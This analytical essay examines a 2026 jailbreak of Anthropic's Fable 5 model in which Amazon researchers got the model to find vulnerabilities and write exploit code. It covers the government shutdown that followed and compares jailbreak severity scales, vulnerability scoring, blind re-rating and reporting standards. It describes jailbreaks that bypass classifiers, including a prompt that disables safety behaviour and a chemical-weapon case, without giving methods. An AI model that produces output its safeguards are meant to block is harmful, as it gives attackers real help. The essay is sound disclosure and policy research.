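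At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source said there had been no earlier sign that the government saw a national security problem, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

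The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

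The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspect requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

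### How serious each side said the finding was

On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without a jailbreak. By 30 June, its more detailed comparisons had shown that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

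Anthropic had strong reasons to play the finding down, since it had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and filed to list its shares. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, which makes it more credible than an assurance alone. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the model had only given the kind of help that defenders need. Anthropic chose her, but she has publicly attacked the sort of confidentiality agreement that Anthropic uses in one of its bounty programmes.

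The weak point in Anthropic's account is its treatment of the exploit code. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code. In its second, it disclosed the code but still described the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet the list it published in early July of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development, under high-risk uses. The code therefore seems to be a kind of output that the safeguards were meant to stop, though code that exploits a minor flaw may do little harm.

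Officials maintained that the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous capabilities and said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic judged the jailbreak's severity by what the researchers had got out of Fable 5, while officials seem to have judged it by what else an attacker might get. Anthropic had contributed to their fear by repeatedly saying that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release.

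The government also had reasons to act that were unrelated to Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list that the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The administration had also fought Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

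The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complain Anthropic released Fable 5 without explicit approval. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the release several times and that nobody in government objected.

Amazon's interests are less clear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offered Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. But it also sells to governments and might have feared blame if it had kept quiet and an attack had followed. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions.

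Some outsiders had a simpler reason to encourage alarm. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, used the publicity to advertise eleven jailbreaks of its own.

### Whether anyone inflated the severity

The public has not seen Amazon's report, Jassy's exact words to Bessent, the names of the other companies that called, or any technical assessment officials made before the order. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but only the company's summary of their view is public.

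This record gives no good reason to call Amazon's report inflated. Nobody disputes that the model found the flaws and wrote the code, and Amazon never published a severity grade that a later reviewer could overturn. Any exaggeration could have happened as the finding passed from researchers to Jassy, then to Bessent and then to Commerce. Jassy was concerned about every developer's models, but the resulting order applied to only one developer.

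The case that the response was excessive is stronger. Shutting down Fable 5 didn't deprive attackers of the help described in Amazon's report, because weaker models that could give the same help stayed online. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and had fewer safeguards to bypass. Anthropic had compared the finding with other models by the evening of the order, so the government's testers could presumably have made a similar check before the order went out.

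Officials could reply that even a small chance of releasing Mythos-level hacking was intolerable. If missing a real danger were 99 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold rule described earlier would justify acting at a probability of 1%. But the jailbreak would justify the order only if it made that danger noticeably more likely than it had seemed on 9 June. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were to be expected, and CNAS notes that the model's documentation described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had developed within hours. If officials found these risks unacceptable, they should have objected before the release.

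The judgement that the response was excessive is based only on the evidence now public. One of the other five companies might have shown officials something worse.

Later tests also support Anthropic's description of its safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 per model. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result is weaker evidence about its safeguards in June. A model that withstands one set of attacks can also fail against another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, mention a jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol across a wide range of harmful requests.

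One dispute is weak evidence of how incentives usually affect severity claims. Anthropic played down the jailbreak while a government that feared blame treated it as alarming, as the earlier predictions would suggest, but they might have said the same things if they had only disagreed about the evidence. The case is also famous because officials reacted so strongly. Jailbreaks that officials heard about and ignored get no attention, so nobody can use this one to estimate how often governments overreact. The case does show that a large investor will not always keep quiet about a flaw in its own investment.

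### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was developing a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. The levels are CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

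A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the rater estimates | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
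| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could be very valuable to expert hackers but too fiddly for most of them to reproduce.

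If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Raters may raise that level but never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other findings, or it has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

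Anthropic's main worked example is a hypothetical in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a very common piece of logging software.

1. The rater first asks what else could have found it at the time. In December 2021, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could, so the capability gain is large.
2. The rater then scores the other three axes and adds everything up. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would get zero for breadth.
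3. Finally, the rater considers raising the level. A hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's listed reasons for doing so, even if the technique is narrow.
4. For a model that finds Log4Shell today, the rater stops at the first step. Every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The model does the same thing in both years, and the grade changes because attackers have better tools. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

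If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the draft would probably also score Amazon's finding CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the draft just after arguing that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and under the draft that argument is enough to end the scoring. Uplift over other tools is what should matter, so this doesn't make the rule wrong. But officials concerned about what the technique might extract next would want to know whether anyone had tried it on harder targets, and Anthropic's published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

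### Where raters still have to use judgement

The choice of existing tools for comparison matters most. A rater has to decide which models are widely available, and whether a rival's model counts if it also needs a jailbreak. If it does, two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model and grade their own jailbreaks CJS-0. Grades will also tend to fall as ordinary models improve, even if attackers are becoming more dangerous, so a government shouldn't treat falling CJS levels as evidence that the total danger from AI hacking is falling.

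Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A famous prompt that gives slightly more help than existing tools could score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes, totaling 13. A secret technique that gives expert hackers a huge advantage, but only against a few targets and with great effort, might score 4 for capability gain and 1, 1 and 0 on the others, totaling 6. Raters could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first's.

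The floor also biases the final grades upwards. Suppose ten jailbreaks all deserve Medium, but two are scored High, six Medium and two Low. The errors cancel out, and the average level is 2.0. If reviewers notice all four errors, they can raise the two Lows but have to leave the two Highs, so the average rises to 2.2. That may be sensible caution in an emergency, but readers who want a best estimate would need to see the original scores as well.

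A developer that wants low grades can also argue that the capability gain is zero, which makes every other axis irrelevant. Or it can keep the discoverability score down by persuading the finder to stay silent. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but someone else can still discover the same technique.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, think one of the main faults in the present system is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to advertise that their models have survived outside attacks, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that companies listen to its findings but contest their severity. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with redacted evidence of clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company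 that never answers a report can't claim to have graded it fairly, though both writers have an interest in higher grades because they find jailbreaks or lead people who do.

On average, software vendors' CVSS scores were close to NVD's, which offers some reassurance. But those scores are public, and outsiders can dispute them. Jailbreak researchers often can't dispute severity ratings in this way. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose their findings without consent. Its new programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking is much more open. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals. Company leaders would have to sign off on any decision to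 overrule the expert and publish how often this happens.

### What the scale takes from CVSS

CJS improves on CVSS in some ways. It accounts for what attackers can already do, lets a grade change over time, and gives raters a reason to grade a finding higher if it is more dangerous in combination with others. Its five levels also imply less precision than CVSS's decimal scores.

But like a CVSS base score, a CJS level combines the consequences of an attack with its ease, so a reader who sees only the level can't tell how much each contributed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* adds that the four axes leave out where the model is being used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a system that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. CVSS has long relied on each organisation to adjust scores for this kind of context, and the article says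 most haven't.

The article also argues that companies shouldn't own the scale used to grade their own models, and favors a neutral body such as OWASP. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are too, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

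The draft gives no data on how often two raters assign a jailbreak the same CJS level. Experienced CVSS users disagreed about much simpler questions, so the drafters should have several people grade the same jailbreaks independently before governments rely on the results.

### Rival scales and the next version

CNAS had proposed a different set of four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older kind of approach, a score from 0 to 10 called JEF:

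JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last is a rating of how dangerous the outputs are.

| Scale | What raises the grade | How the parts combine | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | More help than existing tools, across more tasks, with less effort or secrecy | A sum that raters may only raise | In practice, the developer |
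| CNAS | More kinds of request, longer autonomous work, more dangerous outputs, wider spread | Overall judgement, with no formula | CAISI and the National Security Agency |
| JEF | More vendors, models and subjects affected, and more dangerous outputs | A fixed weighted average | 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks |

The JEF formula is easy to check but gives strange results for a finding like Amazon's. 0DIN counts up to five vendors and 31 models. A jailbreak that worked on only one model could score at most about 6.5, even if it gave attackers that model's most dangerous abilities on every subject. One that worked on every model and subject would score 7.0 even if its danger rating were zero.

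JEF and CJS can also move in opposite directions. If a jailbreak works on rival models too, its JEF score rises because more companies have something to fix. Its CJS level may fall, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The two scales inform different decisions, so a report that uses only one could mislead a reader making the other decision.

CNAS's scale usefully accounts for whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long autonomous task, which matters for hacking and isn't a separate axis in CJS. It would also move grading from developers to government agencies. But the agencies would have their own interests, and the NSA was reportedly seeking controls on Anthropic's models before Amazon made its finding. Government graders would need an appeal process as much as company graders do.

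By November, the work had moved beyond Anthropic and its Glasswing partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the proposal could spare governments from comparing a different scale for each company, but it would leave the industry to decide how its own failures are graded.

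## How AI reports can state severity and check it

A severity level on CVSS, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale or any similar scale merges several judgements into one. Testers can instead write those judgements down separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that a red team finds that a new model can attack the computers of a water plant, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI model can cut off a town's water". The red team could record the same finding like this:

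| Field | Entry | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and how often | The model reached the pump controls of a simulated plant in 6 of 40 attempts (15%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 29%) | Rerun the test on the same version of the model |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, two unpatched flaws in the network, nobody defending it | Repeat the test with safeguards on and defenders present |
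| Attacker assumed | A competent programmer who already has a password for the plant's office network | Compare with the access that past attackers had |
| Gain over existing tools | Small or none: an older public model succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts, so the difference could be chance | Run both models many more times |
| Consequence if used | Up to a day without water for 50,000 people, costing about $5 million | Ask water engineers |
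| Probability of use | 2% that someone uses the model to stop a real plant's pumps within a year of its release | Wait, and score this forecast along with others |
| Rater's confidence | Low: the probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6%, because the testers don't know how many real plants resemble the simulated one | Ask other raters for their own ranges |

The headline has some basis, since the model did reach the controls. But the test doesn't support the claim that anyone can now do this to a real plant, or that the new model made it possible, though a reader could easily conclude both from the headline.

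Separate fields also make disagreements easier to resolve. If another team finds that the older model succeeds just as often as the new one, the testers can correct one field without changing the others. Testers should also be free to write "unknown". NVD's score of 9.8 for a bug in curl's retry timer shows what can happen when raters assume the worst case where information is missing and readers see only the total.

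The conditions field needs particular care because safeguards can hide what a model can do. CSET suggests tests of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. It also recommends testing whole systems, since an AI application may exchange data with other services and fail in ways a test of the model alone would miss.

### Estimating which flaws attackers will use

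Software security has tools that help with some of these fields. FIRST, which owns CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). The inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age and description, online mentions and any public attack code. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

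According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs. It scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where a perfect model would get 1 and random guessing about 0.025. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, so an outside test is more persuasive.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran one on version 4. They imagined a security team that could examine only 5% of new flaws and reconstructed the scores it would have seen 30 days after each flaw became public. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

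| Flaws published | Flaws CISA later listed | Selected by EPSS | Selected by CVSS | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 of 38,368 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 of 15,141 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better in 2025. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which system did better, partly because so many flaws had the same CVSS score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers chose in order of publication. With other ways of breaking the ties, the CVSS list could have caught three to nine of the 40 in 2025 and one to five of the 11 in 2026. EPSS caught 16 in 2025, which is above that year's range, and 3 in 2026, which is within it.

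The test also left out flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30. The 2025 group had 92 of these, more than twice as many as CISA listed afterwards. A team that waited a month to rank its flaws would have been too late for most of the ones CISA listed.

Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. They examined all 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue at the time and found that only 19.9% had ever had an EPSS probability of 50% or more before CISA listed them. A team that acted only on flaws rated above 50% would therefore have missed most exploited flaws, but this doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, and a perfect forecaster would have given each of those 50 a probability of 5%.

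More seriously, 22.4% of the flaws had no EPSS score before CISA listed them. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, accepts that EPSS produces genuine probabilities but objects that outsiders can't see how the developers build the model and that the system depends on donated data.

### Lists of exploited flaws and decision trees

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue began in November 2021, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), which counts 4,599 flaws in VulnCheck's wider list. A listing is the best available evidence that a flaw is usable in practice, but it comes only after an attack. The difference in size between the two lists also suggests that CISA's misses many exploited flaws.

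A third tool, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a decision. In CISA's version, a rater answers four questions:

1. Have attackers exploited the flaw, has someone published a working demonstration, or neither?
2. Would a successful attack give partial or total control?
3. Can attackers automate the attack?
4. How badly would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public?

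A decision tree turns the answers into one of four labels. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means the same with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving leadership and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

Koscinski and colleagues applied the tree to 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which attackers were known to have exploited. All 13 came out as Act if the rater judged the effect on the mission and the public to be high, eight if medium and none if low. This variation isn't a fault in itself, because SSVC is supposed to give different organisations different answers. The result can't show whether SSVC predicts attacks, because the researchers had used CISA's list to answer the first question. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that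 people may interpret such qualitative questions differently.

The US government has nevertheless moved towards this approach. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. They have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check whether an intruder had already got in. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet all the deadlines, so it is too early to know whether the order has prevented any attacks.

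These systems often disagree with one another and with CVSS. Only five of the Microsoft flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems that Koscinski's team compared. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. It notes that power substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money by attacking it. A flaw there could still black out a city, which is a good reason to record consequence and probability separately.

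### What AI findings lack

A version of EPSS for AI findings would have very little data to train on. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 software flaws every month. Nobody has comparable records of jailbreaks that led to real harm, and everyone hopes there will never be any cases involving biological weapons. Misuse of a hosted model also happens in private conversations that usually only the developer can search. Jailbreaks have no common identifiers either, so two companies may count the same one without realising it.

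A catalogue like KEV would be easier to start. Developers could list each jailbreak or dangerous capability they have seen someone use for harm, with the date and the kind of harm, but leave out instructions for using it. A developer's empty list would mean little at first, because developers differ in how hard they look for such cases.

SSVC is the easiest of the three to adapt because a decision tree doesn't need data on thousands of past attacks. An AI version could branch on whether anyone has misused the finding, whether existing tools give the same help, whether an attacker could automate the misuse, and what the model can access in a given deployment. The outcomes could be monitoring, a fix at the next update, an immediate new safeguard or withdrawal of the model. Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP's AIVSS project has added SSVC's decision-tree method to its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

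### Re-rating findings blind

Readers can put more trust in a rater's grades if other people have re-rated a random sample without seeing the first grades, as described earlier. The sample should include Lows and unpublished findings, and someone independent should draw it. At least two new raters should grade it after practising on a few examples that don't count, and the organiser should publish how many grades rose, fell and stayed the same at each level. The developer shouldn't choose the new raters or pay them directly, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed.

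To see why the Lows matter, suppose a laboratory has graded 200 findings High and 800 Low, and the organiser samples 50 of each. The new raters lower 15 of the Highs and raise 5 of the Lows. Each sampled High represents four findings and each sampled Low represents 16, so across the whole set about 60 Highs would fall and about 80 Lows would rise. Without this weighting, the laboratory would seem to exaggerate, because the sample has three times as many reductions as increases. With samples this small, the gap between 60 and 80 could easily be chance, so the check found no clear bias in either direction.

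A blind check of AI-related grades can produce high agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) is a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater graded the threats with AIVSS, and then eight other people applied the same rubric after two practice examples. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

That is far more consistent than the CVSS users in Wunder's survey, who often disagreed with their own earlier ratings. The rubric may explain some of the difference. Raters answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of picking its band, so they had less room to work backwards from the grade they wanted. But the percentage doesn't correct for chance agreement, which would be high if most threats fell into the same band. Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right, because raters using the same rubric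 can all make the same mistake.

### Scoring stated probabilities

When raters give probabilities, anyone can score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the claim held and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a share *c* of claims hold and the rater gives every claim the same probability *p*, the score is

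c × (1 − p)² + (1 − c) × p²

Suppose that reviewers confirm 62% of the findings a rater calls High, which is about what they did with Claude's High and Critical findings in May. A rater who had stated 90% for each would score

0.62 × 0.1² + 0.38 × 0.9² = 0.314

A rater who had stated 62% would score 0.236. Someone who had never looked at the findings could state 50% for all of them and score 0.25, which is better than the overconfident rater's score.

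Raters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, an incentive that a bounty paying more for a High rating doesn't provide. The score also rewards raters who can tell good findings from bad ones. If a rater divided the findings into two equal groups, one with 85% confirmed and the other with 39%, and gave those figures as the probabilities for each group, the score would improve to 0.183.

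All of this depends on which findings the reviewers check. Suppose they start with the most convincing ones and confirm 62% of them, but would confirm only 30% of the rest.

| Stated probability | Score on the findings checked first (62% confirmed) | Score on the rest (30% confirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.570 |
| 62% | 0.236 | 0.312 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 30% | 0.338 | 0.210 |

The rater who looked well calibrated at 62% is right less than half the time on the rest. In the real case, reviewers had checked only about 28% of Claude's High and Critical findings by May. Without any assumption about the others, the share that deserve those ratings could be anywhere from 18% to 89%. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings and doesn't describe the reviewed set as a random sample. Reviewing a few hundred findings drawn at random would narrow that range much more than reviewing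 several thousand chosen for other reasons.

"Confirmed" here also means that another person agreed with the grade. A rater could get an excellent score by learning to predict lenient reviewers.

Brier scores are of little use for checking estimates of rare disasters. If an event has a 0.5% chance, a tester who states 2% will score only about 0.0002 worse on average than one who states 0.5%, and it could take decades to tell them apart. Testers can instead predict smaller things that will be settled within months, such as whether another team will reproduce the result, whether an older model will turn out to do the same thing, or whether someone will post the jailbreak publicly before March. A bad record on such questions is a reason to discount a tester's estimate of a catastrophe, though a good record doesn't prove the estimate is right.

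### Words that stand for numbers

Intelligence agencies have had trouble with vague probability words. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 assigns probability ranges to the words US intelligence analysts use for likelihood. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can be highly confident that an event is unlikely, or judge it likely with low confidence because the only source is weak.

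AI reports could adopt the second rule unchanged, as the last two fields of the water-plant entry do. The probability words suit AI less well, because most estimates for the gravest dangers would fall in the lowest band or below it, where 3% and 0.01% might both be described as "almost no chance". A government would respond very differently to those two figures, so testers need to give the numbers as well.

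### Reporting standards

The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. Version 1 covers tests with set questions about chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
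|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test design and grading | How many questions there were, who graded them and how often the graders agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, margins of error and number of runs |
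| Comparison | How people did on the same test, and how long they had |
| Interpretation | What would have changed the conclusion, who disagreed, and how long staff had to consider the results |

STREAM assesses how clearly a developer reports a test. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully, though readers could then see that it was bad.

Missing details can change how dangerous a model looks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two reports that were accurate but made the models look less worrying. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format with a single correct choice. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report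 mentioned earlier gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they could apply, eight were fully met by at least one report, and 16 were at least partly met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For most tests, two analysts graded the reports independently before the team agreed on a result, and the companies had a chance to object. All three members of the team had helped write STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

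All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure its adoption. Repeating the comparison on 2026 reports would show whether developers now disclose more, but only blind re-rating or outcome data would show whether their severity judgements had become more accurate.

SecureBio follows an expanded version of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published some of its own reports on models it tested before release. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to document their methods, the configuration they tested and the uncertainty in their results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a looser reporting format that draws on existing sources. STREAM doesn't yet cover red-team exercises and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, so it largely leaves out the findings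 most likely to make headlines.

### Thresholds set before the test

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state in advance which results would lead them to call a model more dangerous, and ideally to give that statement to a credible outsider. In their hypothetical example, a company sends its rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. The company will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, such as novices improving by 30 percentage points and red teams getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

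A rule like this makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as unimportant after seeing it. It would equally restrain an outside tester who might otherwise treat any result as alarming. Developers can still change their minds if something unexpected comes up, but they have to disclose the change.

The rule for combining test results matters as much as the threshold for each test. Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, and a dangerous one has a 70% chance.

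| Rule for raising the alarm | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test failed | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least three tests failed | 0.9% | 16% |

A company that picks the rule for combining test results after seeing the scores can reach almost any conclusion it likes. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but hadn't said how it would combine the results.

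### Checking findings that testers withhold

Testers have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working jailbreak or an unfixed software flaw. They can use a hash to prove later that they didn't rewrite a withheld finding. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a text. Changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

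The tester publishes the hash immediately and the text once it is safe to do so. Anyone can then run the formula on the text and check that the result matches the published hash. If the text is short, an outsider could calculate the hashes of "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Critical" and see which one matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and revealing the number later.

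Anthropic does this for flaws that Claude finds, and its ledger held 7,349 hashes in early November 2026. Readers see only a hash and a date for each flaw until Anthropic has told the maintainer about it.

A hash proves that a text hasn't changed, but the text may still be false. A dishonest tester could also commit to two opposite predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Keeping every hash on a public list helps, and Anthropic leaves withdrawn entries on its ledger with a label. But the company doesn't have to reveal what they contained, so readers should watch how many entries are withdrawn. Anthropic also warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the date it calculated the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone outside Anthropic saved a copy of the page.

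AI testers could put the severity grade, the probability and their reasons in the text they commit to. For findings that nobody should ever publish, such as a route to a biological weapon, a government institute could read the full text, check it against the hash and state publicly whether the evidence supported the grade. McCaslin and colleagues already recommend such outside statements for details that a developer withholds.

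### Warning early without proof

The main objection is that this could silence people who are right to be worried. A tester who notices early signs that a model could help someone cause a pandemic can't yet demonstrate it, and by the time someone can, it may be too late. Developers could also exploit the fields by insisting that a report isn't ready until every field is complete.

The second danger is real, so no field should be required for publication. Testers can enter "unknown" or "we have not tested this", because the fields are meant to show readers how much the tester knows.

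A flaw with a low probability can also be a high priority. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, that had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication. That put it in the top 5%, since most flaws score far lower. Three weeks later the probability had risen to 63.8%, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited in March 2026. A team working down from the highest probability would have looked at it in the first week, even though a 50% cutoff would have excluded it.

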